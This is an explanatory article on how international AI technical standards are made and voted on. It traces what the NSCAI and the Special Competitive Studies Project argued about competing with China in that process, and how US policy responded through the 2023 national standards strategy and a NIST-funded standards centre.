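# The NSCAI and the Special Competitive Studies Project on AI standards and competition with China

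## How technical standards are made, and who the two American groups are

A technical standard is an agreed specification of how a product, process or system should work, or how people should describe or test it. Most standards are voluntary. Companies, engineers and officials write them in committees run by standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the engineers' association IEEE. Since 2017 some of these committees have been writing standards for artificial intelligence. In 2020 and 2021 a US federal commission, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), argued that China was trying to shape that work and that the United States should organise to lead it. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that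 the NSCAI's chairman and executive director founded as the commission closed, still argues this. Their position, the contest view, is that leadership in standards is part of strategic competition with China and needs government backing. Its plausibility depends a good deal on how much power a standard has and how far one country can steer the people who write it.

### What a standard does

The USB-C socket on a phone follows a standard that a consortium of electronics firms published in 2014 and the IEC adopted two years later. The standard sets the dimensions of the plug and the function of each of its 24 pins. A cable from one maker fits a laptop from another because both makers followed it. This gives buyers more choice and makers a bigger market, but companies that had built something different bear the cost.

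AI standards mostly deal with less tangible things. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, ISO's term for the policies and procedures an organisation uses to control its development or use of AI. An organisation that follows the standard has to assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, audit itself and correct the problems it finds, but its models don't have to reach a set accuracy score. An outside auditor can then certify that the organisation meets the requirements. SC 42, the AI standards subcommittee that ISO and IEC created jointly in 2017, developed the standard. Unlike standards that make products fit together, a standard of this kind is influential because it defines what counts as adequate care, which is partly a question of values.

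### How a voluntary standard becomes hard to avoid

A committee's approval does not by itself oblige anyone to follow a standard such as USB-C or ISO/IEC 42001, but pressure to do so often comes from customers. As more devices use a connector, it becomes more useful, and a firm that sells an incompatible one has worse prospects. This can happen without a standards body. Adobe released the PDF format in 1993, and it became a de facto standard, one established through use, long before ISO approved it in 2008. Large buyers can also make a standard necessary for their suppliers. If a hospital or a ministry asks for a certificate in its tender, a supplier needs one to win the contract, even if the law doesn't require it.

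Regulators can go further and make a standard compulsory. Since the end of 2024, the European Union has required new phones sold there to charge through USB-C. Apple, which had used its own connector for a decade, switched before the rule took effect. ISO and IEC expect some of their texts to end up in law. On the cover of the final draft of their AI management standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), they reminded voters that national regulations might one day refer to such documents. The standard has since become a European one, and the Slovenian standards institute published it as a national standard in May 2026, as SIST's *Information technology* (2026) records. European adoption does not make it compulsory. Under the EU's AI Act, though, a company that follows a standard the European Commission has formally cited for the purpose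 is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. A company may prove compliance in another way, but it must do the extra work and pay for it itself.

Trade law strengthens international standards. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade obliges governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. The directives that ISO/IEC (2026) issue to their committees start from this special status and from the six principles, including openness, impartiality and consensus, that the WTO uses to judge whether a standard is international. A government that dislikes an international standard can still write a different national rule, but it may have to defend that rule in a trade dispute. The agreement covers goods, so how far it applies to AI sold as an online service is less certain.

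Some standards also earn money for companies whose patents they include. Suppose a company patents a way of encoding a radio signal and proposes it to a committee drafting a mobile phone standard. If the committee adopts the technique, every phone maker that follows the standard must use it, and the company can charge them for a licence. Such a patent is called a standard-essential patent. Standards bodies usually ask participants to disclose these patents and license them on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, but leave the price to negotiation and the courts. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, announced in 2021 that it would charge at most $2.50 per handset for its patents on 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. At that maximum, 100 million phones would bring in $250 million.

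Patents give companies a strong motive to shape standards in telecoms and video coding. That motive is much weaker for a standard like ISO/IEC 42001, because a firm would struggle to patent a practice such as keeping a risk register. A company mostly gains a head start from such a standard, if the committee's idea of good practice resembles what the company already does.

### Who writes them, and who votes

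The main bodies differ in whom they admit, and so in how a government can make itself felt.

| Body | Members | How a text passes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | One national body per country, private in some countries and governmental in others | Ballot of national bodies, one vote each |
| ITU | Governments, with companies and universities as non-governmental members | Mostly by consensus; governments hold the votes |
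| IEEE | Individual engineers or, in some projects, companies | 75 per cent of the balloting group must respond, and 75 per cent of the yes and no votes must be yes |

At the ITU, a United Nations agency, a foreign ministry or telecoms ministry can speak and vote for its country. Ministries have no such seat at the IEEE, where Chinese and American companies take part on equal terms. ISO and IEC fall between the two, because members represent countries but are not always government bodies. In ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, represents the United States, and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), a government agency, represents China. An early membership list from SC 42 shows 22 participating countries and 14 observers. By December 2020, according to ISO, there were 31 participating countries and 16 observers.

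An ISO/IEC standard begins as a proposal. Two thirds of the participating members who vote must accept it, and in a committee the size of SC 42 at least five of them must also promise to provide experts. Those experts draft the text in a working group. National bodies then comment on successive drafts until the committee's chair judges there is consensus, which the directives define as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues, not unanimity. Countries vote on the text only after that, in a 12-week ballot and usually again on a final draft.

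For both ballots, ISO/IEC require that two thirds of the votes cast by participating members be in favour and that no more than a quarter of all votes cast be against. Abstentions and "no" votes submitted without technical comments do not count.

If 30 participating countries vote yes or no on a draft, eight votes against (26.7 per cent) block it, even though the other 22 countries (73 per cent) voted in favour. With seven against (23.3 per cent), the draft passes. A country therefore needs 22 others to vote with it to pass a draft, and seven others to block one.

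Every national body may vote at this stage, including those that took no part in the committee, but the two-thirds requirement counts only the votes of participating members. A draft can therefore meet the limit on "no" votes, with at least 75 per cent support overall, and still fail. If 18 participating members split 11 to 7 and 12 outsiders all vote yes, only 23.3 per cent of the votes are negative, but the draft fails because just 61 per cent of the participating members support it. A country therefore cannot make up for weak support among participating members by recruiting friendly outsiders for the last ballot. It could encourage those outsiders to join the committee beforehand, which any national body may do at any time.

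With numbers like these, influence depends more on who proposes the work, sends experts and drafts the text in the earlier stages. Committee offices also matter. The secretariat, the administrative lead of a committee, prepares drafts and agendas and nominates the chair. But the directives require the secretariat and the chair to act "in a purely international capacity", and the chair has no vote.

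ISO lists ANSI as SC 42's secretariat and Wael Diab as its chair until the end of 2027. Diab was an American appointee and a senior director at Huawei when he took the post, according to ANSI's *National Experts Sought for New Standards Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The directives now limit each person to nine years as a committee's chair, so the post should change hands when his term ends. In the 2024 list of officers from ISO/IEC JTC 1, the parent committee, the leaders of SC 42's five main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China.

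### The American and Chinese systems

Industry leads standards-setting in the United States. ANSI doesn't write standards; it accredits the private organisations that do, and it casts the American vote at ISO. A technical advisory group, commonly run by a private association, develops the position for that vote. Its members include companies, universities, public agencies and other interested parties, and a federal agency that joins is one member among many. Under the rules that AAMI, a medical technology association, publishes for one such group, members confirm officers by majority, and more important decisions need two thirds of those voting.

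In the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, Congress required federal agencies to use standards from voluntary, consensus-based bodies instead of ones written by government, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. The act also made the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, responsible for coordinating federal work on standards. Circular A-119, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, explains how agencies should apply the policy and encourages them to take part in the private committees. Neither the act nor the circular lets the federal government order a company to send its engineers to standards meetings in Geneva or choose which proposals they bring.

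In China the state leads standard-setting. SAC plans and issues national standards, some of them legally binding, and organises the country's participation in ISO and IEC. In 2018 it began a research project with the Chinese Academy of Engineering, called "China Standards 2035", to work out a long-term strategy. The project ended in 2020, and in October 2021 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the policy that followed it, a national standardisation outline. The outline calls for Chinese bodies to be more active in international standards work. It also calls for the market to supply standards on an equal footing with the government, and for China to convert at least 85 per cent of international standards into its own by 2025. The outline is therefore in good part a plan to adopt foreign standards and reduce state control at home, although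 Western readers often take it as a plan to export Chinese standards.

The two systems differ, but the contrast is easy to exaggerate. Chinese companies supply many of the engineers who do the technical work, and American agencies have staff on many committees. The clearer difference is that the Chinese government can set a national goal for standards and direct public bodies and money towards it, while the US government has mostly relied on companies to decide that the work is worth doing. The NSCAI came to think that relying on companies was no longer enough.

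### The commission and its successor

Congress created the NSCAI in 2018, in section 1051 of the defence authorisation act for 2019. The NSCAI's *Final Report* describes its task as advising the President and Congress on how to develop AI and related technologies to meet the country's defence and national security needs. The law listed subjects to examine, including competitiveness, research funding, the workforce, military risk and ethics. It did not name international technical standards, and the closest items were the establishment of data standards and trends in international cooperation and competitiveness. The commission could only make recommendations. It delivered interim reports from 2019 and a final report in March 2021, and closed that October.

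The NSCAI had 15 members. Congress nominated 12 of them, the Secretary of Defense two and the Secretary of Commerce one, according to the list the NSCAI published. The chair was Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, and the vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. According to the NSCAI's *Commissioner Bios*, four others held senior posts at large technology companies: Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, Andy Jassy was chief executive of Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Andrew Moore headed AI at Google Cloud. The rest included a former telecoms regulator, a NASA laboratory scientist, a university president and the head of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies.

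Horvitz and Moore abstained from voting on chapters 2 and 11 of the commission's final report because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. Those chapters deal with the foundations of future defence and with AI innovation at home. The report discusses international standards mainly in chapter 15, on which VentureBeat reported no abstentions.

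The commission's early work was not open to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued for access, and a court ordered the commission to open its meetings and records, according to *Playing Both Sides*, by the group's counsel Winters (2022). By the time of its final report, NSCAI said it had held five public plenary sessions and released more than 2,500 pages of material.

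Schmidt announced SCSP on 5 October 2021, within days of the commission's end. Its board included three former defence and security officials, Work, Michèle Flournoy and Nadia Schadlow, as well as Mac Thornberry, the former congressman who had nominated Schmidt to the commission. SCSP's remit is wider than the NSCAI's. It makes recommendations on long-term American competitiveness in AI and other emerging technologies, across the economy and society as well as national security. It has no mandate from Congress and is privately funded. SCSP's launch notice, *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), describes it as a private foundation and a subsidiary of another private foundation, the Schmidt Innovation Fund. Winters names the funder as the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation.

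Ylli Bajraktari was the NSCAI's executive director, according to the commission's *Staff List*, and has run SCSP as chief executive from the start. He told a Senate forum on AI, in *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, that he and Schmidt had founded SCSP at the urging of Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state. They modeled it on the Special Studies Project that Kissinger had led for Nelson Rockefeller in the 1950s, which gathered prominent Americans to plan national strategy for the Cold War.

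## What the commission argued and recommended in 2020 and 2021

The NSCAI made its fullest case on standards in an interim report of October 2020. Its staff had interviewed technology companies, including Microsoft, that summer about the work of standards committees. The commission concluded that the federal government should organise itself to promote American interests in those committees while leaving industry in the lead. It kept that aim in its final report in March 2021 and made it part of a much larger plan for an alliance of democracies.

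### The case in October 2020

The commission began its argument with the claim that, since at least 2015, the Chinese government had reshaped its domestic standards system and pursued a "concerted strategy to influence international standards setting". It expected Beijing to publish "China Standards 2035" within months, as a blueprint for leading standards-setting for AI, 5G and networked devices. The resulting national outline did not appear until a year later.

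The commission said China was spreading its standards partly through international standards committees. The government paid for research and for training people to develop standards. Chinese participation grew at ISO, IEC, IEEE and the ITU, and the Communist Party encouraged participants to volunteer for leadership posts. The commission said China also encouraged other countries to adopt its standards through the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure investment abroad. It cited a count by the newspaper China Daily of 85 cooperation agreements on standards with 49 countries and regions, but did not say how many had led a country to adopt a Chinese standard. It warned that technology might eventually split into two spheres if some countries followed Chinese standards and others followed international ones.

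The commission had firmer numbers for committee secretariats. Between 2011 and 2020, the number China held rose by 73 per cent at ISO and 67 per cent at the IEC. The numbers held by Germany and Japan stayed flat, and the number held by the United States fell. The commission took these figures from the US-China Business Council, an association of American companies that do business in China. The commission repeated the growth rates without the totals, so readers could not tell how many secretariats China held or whether it had overtaken any other country.

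The commission noted in its footnotes that the United States and its allies had for years urged China to take a larger part in international standards bodies, hoping that it would then adopt more international standards. It also noted there that China had sought advice from ANSI and from the German, British and French standards bodies before passing its 2017 standardisation law. Greater Chinese participation was therefore partly what Washington had asked for, and the complaint had to be about how the Chinese participants behaved. The commission said little about that behaviour. It referred to "concerning behaviors" and said, based on an interview with industry representatives, that other newcomers were copying China's strategy. It gave no example of an AI standard that China had distorted to serve its own interests.

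The commission then argued that early influence over a standard brings commercial benefits. A company whose products already match an international standard starts ahead of rivals that must redesign theirs. This lead can last because switching becomes expensive for everyone once customers and suppliers have built around the standard. The commission also pointed to the income from standard-essential patents, but acknowledged that firms that can't afford the royalties may not adopt the standard. It made these points about standards in general and did not examine how well they apply to a standard on managing AI risk.

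The commission was also concerned about trade. In a 2019 survey by the same business council, 30 per cent of member companies reported standards-related protectionism in China. According to the commission, this happens because China adds its own standards on top of international ones, which keeps foreign products out and shelters young Chinese firms. The grievance is fair, but it supports a different conclusion from the rest of the argument. The remedy is for China to use international standards more, and it is more likely to use standards that its own experts helped to write.

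The last premise was that the American government did too little. In a February 2019 executive order on AI, President Trump had told NIST to plan federal work on AI standards. NIST's plan, published that August, called for a standards coordinator, better training and career rewards for staff who do this work, more supporting research and more partnerships with companies. The commission thought the plan was a solid foundation and wanted the government to build on it. Taking part properly is expensive because an expert needs a salary and a travel budget, and an editor of a standard may have to attend for years. Large companies can pay for that more easily than small ones. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, had complained that tight budgets too often kept federal agencies from contributing.

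The commission also repeated NIST's warning that a standard written too early can hold back a technology that is still changing, while one written too late may not fit what companies have already built. An agency therefore needs people who know a field well enough to judge when to push for a standard.

In 2020 the commission's case on standards rested mainly on commercial advantage and national security. It hardly argued that standards carry political values. It did write that the US government had recognised standards as integral to protecting the country's "national security, values, and economic prosperity". It also wanted standards for testing AI systems against "shared values", such as fairness, interpretability, reliability and robustness. Engineers can try to measure all four, and a Chinese regulator might want them too. The commission did not claim that a standard drafted by Chinese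 engineers would spread censorship or surveillance.

The commission took an awkward position on politics inside standards committees. It wrote that the United States "strongly believes that standards bodies should remain apolitical", then asked the government both to champion standards that promote American interests and to reaffirm the neutrality of the bodies that write them. A government can do both if it sends good engineers who argue on the technical merits, but this is harder to maintain when security officials have settled the country's position beforehand. Industry representatives had told the commission that they favoured closer coordination if industry stayed in the lead, and the commission endorsed that condition as a safeguard.

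### The four recommendations

The commission's proposals on standards were recommendations 5 to 8. In recommendation 5, it asked the President to issue an executive order creating a task force of officials from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security and from the intelligence agencies. These officials would share information about threats, identify the national security interests at stake in AI standards and agree on priorities. The task force would also explore setting up a regular forum with industry, where officials could explain their security concerns and both sides could discuss problems in how a standards body was being run.

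The same order would tell agencies to pay for their experts to attend meetings, do the supporting research and volunteer for posts such as editor. The commission suggested that the State Department train both government and company experts in diplomacy. Finally, NIST would encourage the private sector to set up and fund a Standardization Center, modelled on a centre that companies had created in 2000 to warn each other about cyber threats. Companies would use the new centre to exchange good practice on standards and coordinate research, so that American firms arrived at committees better prepared.

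In Recommendation 6, the commission asked Congress to fund at least ten full-time staff. NIST would get at least five of them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence would get at least one, and so would each of four departments: Energy, Homeland Security, Defense and State. It gave no dollar figure for these positions in 2020.

In Recommendation 7, the commission proposed grants of $1 million a year in total for small and medium-sized American AI companies, run by the Small Business Administration in coordination with NIST. Firms could spend the money on research, training, drafting proposals and going to meetings. If each firm received $50,000, the programme would support 20 firms. This would help a little, and it would bring in companies whose interests may differ from those of the large firms that already attend. Having to rebuild a product to meet a standard hurts a small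 company more than a large one.

Recommendation 8 concerned the content of the standards. The commission wanted the government, with industry and allies, to promote international standards in areas that matter for defence and security:

- safety and reliability
- technologies that protect privacy
- the sharing, labelling and documentation of data
- the measurement of performance against shared values
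- audit trails for high-stakes systems
- interoperability, including benchmarks for the explanations that models produce

Most items on this list would suit a hospital or a bank as well as an army, so they were easier to pursue in civilian committees.

The commission was less clear about how the government would get its positions adopted. An industry committee called INCITS/AI develops American positions for SC 42, and the commission wrote that the government must make sure this committee is aware of national security interests. It went further in the action it proposed for NIST, which was to coordinate the government's positions "to ensure those positions are reflected" by such groups. But the commission did not propose giving federal agencies more weight in these groups, so NIST could only try to persuade companies that disagreed with the government about a draft.

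### The final report: from NIST to the State Department

NSCAI's 756-page final report, published in March 2021, covered subjects from weapons to university funding, and standards were a small part of it. It kept the general philosophy of the commission's 2020 standards proposals, which called for public money and coordination to support engineers who mostly worked for companies. The introduction to NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), dated January, argued that companies and universities should make most of the country's progress in AI. But even large technology firms could not be expected to match China's resources, it said, so the country would need a "hybrid approach" combining government and private effort.

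In NSCAI's *Chapter 15*, on the international technology order, the commission treated standards as part of a contest between democratic and authoritarian governments, rather than mainly as a source of commercial advantage, as it had before. It described an authoritarian challenge with five elements, including the spread of tools for repression, China's leverage over countries that use its infrastructure, and a threat to the unity of democratic allies as a bloc able to shape "global technology norms and standards". The commission now wanted democracies to develop standards together, "in support of democratic values".

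To lead the effort it chose the State Department, which would write an International Science and Technology Strategy with other agencies. At its centre was an Emerging Technology Coalition of allies and partners. The commission gave the coalition seven areas in which to align policy:

1. standards and norms
2. joint research
3. the defence of democracy and human rights, including against censorship and illiberal surveillance
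4. data-sharing
5. the promotion and protection of innovation, including through export controls and investment screening
6. the development of talent
7. the launch of an International Digital Democracy Initiative

Standards and norms came first, though the commission did not say that the order was a ranking.

A coalition makes sense because no country can pass or block an ISO/IEC draft alone, and allies that coordinate beforehand would have an advantage. But this would be close to what the commission had objected to in 2020, when it wanted standards bodies free from "nation state bias or favoritism". The commission presumably thought the difference was that democracies would be defending the integrity of the process, though delegates from countries outside the coalition might find that difference hard to see.

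The International Digital Democracy Initiative would align the members' foreign aid to help other countries buy AI and digital systems that met norms of openness, privacy, security and reliability, as an alternative to Chinese infrastructure. Although the commission did not describe the initiative as a standards programme, it could have worked as one, because countries tend to keep using the specifications that came with their network equipment. In that respect it addressed the concern about the Belt and Road Initiative that the commission had raised the year before.

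The strategy would also include a national plan for the tools of American foreign policy, including foreign aid, development finance, targeted export controls and methods for shaping international technical standards. The commission wanted to put the State Department in charge, but it wrote that no one there clearly led on emerging technology and that allies were regularly unsure whom to call. It therefore also wanted to reorganise the department.

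*Appendix E*, the funding table in NSCAI's final report, shows more exactly what the commission kept from 2020. Four lines in the table deal directly with standards. The amounts are annual, starting in fiscal year 2022, and the commission called them initial estimates.

| Purpose | October 2020 | March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff to coordinate AI standards across agencies | At least ten people, no dollar figure | $3.3 million for 11 people, with travel and administration |
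| Grants for small and medium-sized firms | $1 million | $1 million |
| Grants for scholars and researchers to take part in standards work | Not among the standards proposals | $5 million |
| Public diplomacy on AI standards | Not among the standards proposals | $2 million |

The eleventh person was for the US Agency for International Development, the government's foreign aid agency, which fits the new interest in developing countries. The $3.3 million works out at $300,000 per person, which is plausible for specialists who travel often. The State Department was to receive the money for scholars and for public diplomacy, which together made up $7 million of the $11.3 million for standards, or just over 60 per cent. NIST and industry had been at the centre of the plan in 2020, but by March 2021 most of the proposed new money was for diplomats and academics. The task force and the Standardization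 Center are missing from the table, but this does not show that the commission had dropped them, because the table lists only federal spending and the commission had meant industry to fund the centre.

These sums are small compared with the others in the report. The 24 lines that NSCAI listed for chapter 15 add up to about $1.7 billion a year, nearly all of it for development finance and foreign aid, and standards account for less than 1 per cent. Standards work needs skilled people more than equipment, so even ten or so extra officials could make a difference in committees where a few dozen experts do the drafting. But if the commission believed that China's campaign threatened American leadership, the response it proposed was cheap and still relied on companies to do most of the work.

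### A dialogue with China

The commission also wanted the United States to talk to China about standards. In NSCAI's *Chapter 9*, on competition and cooperation, it wrote that the government must "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it". But in the chapter's blueprint, which gave the government detailed instructions, it also proposed a regular, high-level science and technology dialogue between the two countries. The State Department would lead the dialogue in close coordination with the White House science office. The two countries would look for joint work on problems such as climate change, public health and natural disasters, and each could raise complaints about how the other used new technologies. Military AI would go to a separate security dialogue, so that worsening relations would not disrupt talks about avoiding war.

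In this plan, the commission listed "international standards and norms" among current challenges, alongside data privacy, supply chain risk and intellectual property, and asked for a roadmap with milestones on each. It did not include them among the subjects for joint research. It wanted the dialogue to press China "to abide by international rules and norms", but warned that talking would not resolve every difference. "International standards and norms" could mean technical standards for AI, rules of good behaviour between states, or both.

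Whether such talks are compatible with trying to win depends on what each side stands to lose. Suppose two countries each prefer their own design for connecting AI systems. Each gains 10 if both adopt its design, 6 if both adopt the other's, and 2 if they adopt different designs. They will compete, because 10 is better than 6, but they also have good reason to talk, because either would rather accept the other's design than have no common standard. This case resembles the commercial argument the commission made in 2020.

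Suppose one country believes that the other's design would help a hostile government spy on its citizens, and so values a shared standard based on that design at 0. It would then prefer separate standards and have much less to discuss. The more the commission treated standards as carriers of democratic or authoritarian values, as it did in chapter 15, the closer it came to this second case. Its commercial argument is therefore easier to reconcile with the dialogue than its argument from values. A compromise seems quite possible on a standard for labelling data, say, but would be much harder on one for face recognition in public places.

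The commission recommended that the United States first invest at home, protect critical technologies and coordinate with its allies, and then pursue cooperation with China "from a position of strength". A country with good engineers in the standards committees and allies behind it can expect better terms, so this order makes sense as a bargaining strategy. It could also postpone the talks indefinitely, because the commission did not say how much strength would be enough. Its 2020 standards proposals likewise set no targets for secretariats, leadership posts or adopted texts that would show whether the United States was winning.

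The two governments also could not have settled a standard between themselves, because any agreement would still have needed the support of SC 42's other members. The dialogue might have been more useful for narrower matters, such as China's extra domestic requirements or foreign companies' access to the committees that write them. The commission left the details to the State Department. It suggested agencies to lead the talks on climate, health, food safety and natural disasters, but none for standards, although NIST was the obvious candidate.

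## What the Special Competitive Studies Project added, and what the government did

SCSP adopted the commission's argument, and the commission's executive director moved to SCSP. Between 2022 and early 2025, it put more weight on political values and on winning over developing countries, and less on the staff posts and small grants whose costs the commission had estimated. Meanwhile, the Biden and Trump administrations took several steps that resemble what the two bodies had asked for.

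### Allies and "swing states"

SCSP's *Remaking U.S. Global Leadership in the Age of Technology Competition* is the foreign policy chapter of a long September 2022 report on national competitiveness. In its main passage on standards, which is one paragraph, SCSP wrote that "market-driven and private sector-led tech standards should remain the gold standard", but that governments had to do more to resist pressure from China and, to a lesser extent, Russia. It feared that the two countries would use independent expert bodies to build top-down control into internet technologies in the name of cybersecurity, and to restrict the flow of data. It wanted the United States to make participation in standards work easier for US-based researchers and to back candidates from allied countries for leadership posts.

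This worry was more about networks than about AI. A network standard can plausibly be a means of political control. For instance, a protocol that tied every connection to a verified identity would help a censor find people. It is harder to see how a requirement to keep a register of AI risks would enable such control. SCSP did not say which Chinese or Russian proposals it had in mind, and the passage does not mention AI standards.

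SCSP proposed a "DemTech" alliance of the democracies that lead in technology. The members would coordinate regulation and investment, and one of their first jobs could be to coordinate "democratic leadership" in standards bodies. A smaller group, including Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Finland and the EU, would start early on the networks that come after 5G and work together on research, patents, standards and finance. Much of this follows the Emerging Technology Coalition that the NSCAI proposed in 2021. SCSP went further than the NSCAI in wanting the US government to count it as a win when an ally's company got a contract that would otherwise have gone to a Chinese one, in fields such as 5G equipment where the leading companies may not be American.

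In an ISO or IEC vote among 30 countries, such an alliance with eight members could block a draft but would need 15 more votes to pass one of its own. Some of those votes would have to come from what SCSP called "swing states", countries that don't want to be locked in to either American or Chinese technology. SCSP valued these countries for their markets, location and resources, but did not mention their votes in standards bodies.

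The offer SCSP proposed for the swing states was mostly commercial. The United States and its allies would put together packages of networks, applications, services and loans, with a "DemTech Bank" pooling allied money. SCSP also advised them to tone down the rhetoric about democracy, because the colonial past makes such talk suspect in poorer countries and because China is the main trading partner of many of them. The advice fits poorly with the names of the alliance and the bank, but it is probably right about the audience, since a minister who wants a cheap and reliable phone network will ask about the price first.

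SCSP gave talks with China a smaller role than the NSCAI had. It still wanted the two governments to talk, mainly to prevent miscalculation and make each side's red lines clear, but unlike the commission it did not put standards on the agenda. It wrote that such dialogues had not yet been productive and that China had used them for political gain.

### "The Silent Struggle"

SCSP made a fuller case in *The Silent Struggle*, a newsletter that its staff member Ananmay Agarwal wrote between Donald Trump's re-election in November 2024 and his inauguration in January 2025. Agarwal argued that standards can spread values such as openness and privacy or, in China's case, "state control, surveillance, and curbed freedoms". The NSCAI had not gone that far in 2020, when it argued mainly from commerce and security. Agarwal also made his case in a podcast, which NewsUSA drew on for its feature *How Standards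 Will Help the United States Retain Global Tech Power*, published on 16 January 2025.

The newsletter's examples support the older commercial claim better than this one. Agarwal wrote that Chinese influence over 5G standards had allowed Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker, to dominate the world market, and that China was promoting its 5G standards through the Belt and Road Initiative. In September 2024 the ITU approved three standards that the Chinese Academy of Sciences and China Telecom had developed for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. They deal with how networks work with AI and virtual reality. These examples concern market position and committee activity, and Agarwal did not point to a clause in any standard that makes surveillance or censorship easier.

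Agarwal also warned that the spread of Chinese-led standards could enable espionage and data theft by giving Beijing leverage over networks and supply chains. But anyone can build to a published specification, so a Swedish company could make equipment that follows a standard drafted in Beijing. The risk of spying depends mostly on who makes and maintains the equipment, and standards add to that risk only if writing them helps Chinese companies win contracts to supply it.

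The NSCAI had already made most of Agarwal's recommendations: more research money, more federal experts on the committees, and closer work with industry and allies. Agarwal also wanted the United States to host more of the committees' work. The new proposal was for the United States to offer developing countries competing standards so that they would not be locked into Chinese ones. Agarwal's model was the Blue Dot Network, which the United States, Japan and Australia launched in 2019 to certify infrastructure projects that meet set quality criteria.

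A competing standard by itself does little for a poor country. Suppose a Chinese company offers a city a traffic and camera system for $80 million with a state loan, and an allied company offers one that follows a better standard for $100 million without a loan. The city may well value the better standard, but probably not enough to pay $20 million more and arrange its own financing. The loans that SCSP proposed in 2022 would address this problem, but the newsletter left them out.

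It is also unclear what the new standards would compete with. If Agarwal meant specifications that the United States and its allies would promote outside ISO and the ITU, the plan could cause the split into two technical spheres that the NSCAI had warned of. If Agarwal meant international standards that American engineers had helped to write, a split is less likely, but the idea is not new.

Standards had a small place in SCSP's other writing of the period. *Welcome to the Arena* (2025), which compared the two countries across 12 technologies, listed influence over global standards among its key findings, with 6G and quantum technology as examples. In the same findings, SCSP judged that the United States led in AI and China in 5G infrastructure. The six principles in *Foreign Policy in the Age of Technology Competition* mention standards only in calling for new international institutions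 that could enforce "the norms and standards of today". Here too SCSP drew its examples from networks, or gave none, and said little about the committees that write AI standards.

### The national strategy of 2023

In May 2023 the White House published a national standards strategy for critical and emerging technologies, including AI. In July 2024 it published the roadmap for carrying out the strategy, *U.S. Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies*. The strategy has four objectives: more investment, wider participation, a better trained workforce, and integrity and inclusivity in the standards process. These are divided into eight lines of effort, each with a rough forerunner in the work of the NSCAI or SCSP.

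| Line of effort | Closest earlier proposal | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| Fund research that prepares for standards | Supporting research by federal agencies | NSCAI, 2020 |
| Support standards on risk, security and resilience | Standards on safety, reliability and robustness | NSCAI, 2020 |
| Remove barriers for companies | Grants for small and medium-sized firms | NSCAI, 2020 |
| Improve communication between government and industry | Regular forum with industry | NSCAI, 2020 |
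| Increase American and like-minded countries' influence in the leadership of standards bodies | Support for allied candidates | SCSP, 2022 |
| Train a new standards workforce | Training in diplomacy for experts | NSCAI, 2020 |
| Deepen cooperation with allies | Emerging Technology Coalition; DemTech alliance | NSCAI, 2021; SCSP, 2022 |
| Broaden representation | Grants for scholars and researchers | NSCAI, 2021 |

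The match is less impressive than it looks, because most plans for standards would contain items this general. Several were already in NIST's 2019 plan for AI standards, which the NSCAI had built on. In the roadmap's background section, the White House traced its approach to a federal subcommittee on standards formed in 2010, later guidance for agencies, and ANSI's strategy for the American system. It did not mention the NSCAI or SCSP there. Agarwal claimed no credit for SCSP, despite having a reason to do so.

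Agarwal did present the strategy as a response to China, and so does *The United States Needs a National Standards Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The White House was more guarded. In the 2023 strategy, it accused unnamed "strategic competitors" of using standards for authoritarian ends. In the opening and background sections of the roadmap, it referred only to an "increasingly complex and dynamic international standards landscape", and the example in its footnote is an EU guide to product rules.

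The government also had NIST oversee the work instead of the State Department, which the NSCAI had finally settled on as leader. The immediate tasks in the roadmap were modest. Agencies were to look for chances to do more research and attend more committees, and to track and evaluate their existing grants, training programmes and international agreements.

NIST's outside advisers were supportive but uneasy. A subcommittee led by Jason Matusow, who ran Microsoft's standards group, took evidence from industry, universities and standards organisations. The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *Report on NIST Leadership for the Implementation of the U.S. Standards Strategy* (2024) presents the results. The experts all welcomed the strategy but warned the government not to use it as an excuse to take control of the standards system. The warning is unsurprising, since most of them came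 from companies and industry bodies that benefit from leading that system, but some of their points don't depend on that interest.

The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology criticized people in Washington for tending to assume that standards for every new technology work like those for mobile phones. It called this assumption "not only factually incorrect, but also dangerous", because patents, business models and the right moment for a standard differ from field to field. The criticism applies equally to SCSP, whose main example was 5G.

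The experts also found that "no global, systemic barriers" kept Americans out of international standards work, though there were practical obstacles. Small companies often did not know which standards were under way or whether they mattered to their business, and flying a senior engineer to meetings abroad was expensive for them. It had also become harder to hold international meetings in the United States. These findings support the case for the NSCAI's small grants more than the idea that China is shutting Americans out.

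### A centre for standards

In October 2024 NIST awarded $15 million to ASTM International, an American standards organisation, to set up a centre that would support American participation in international standards for emerging technologies. Its partners included ANSI and IEEE (ASTM International, 2024). *Center of Excellence for Advancing Standardization for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (Leaman, 2025) lists the funding as up to $6 million for the first two years, then up to $3 million a year for three more. The later payments depend on a yearly review and on Congress providing the money.

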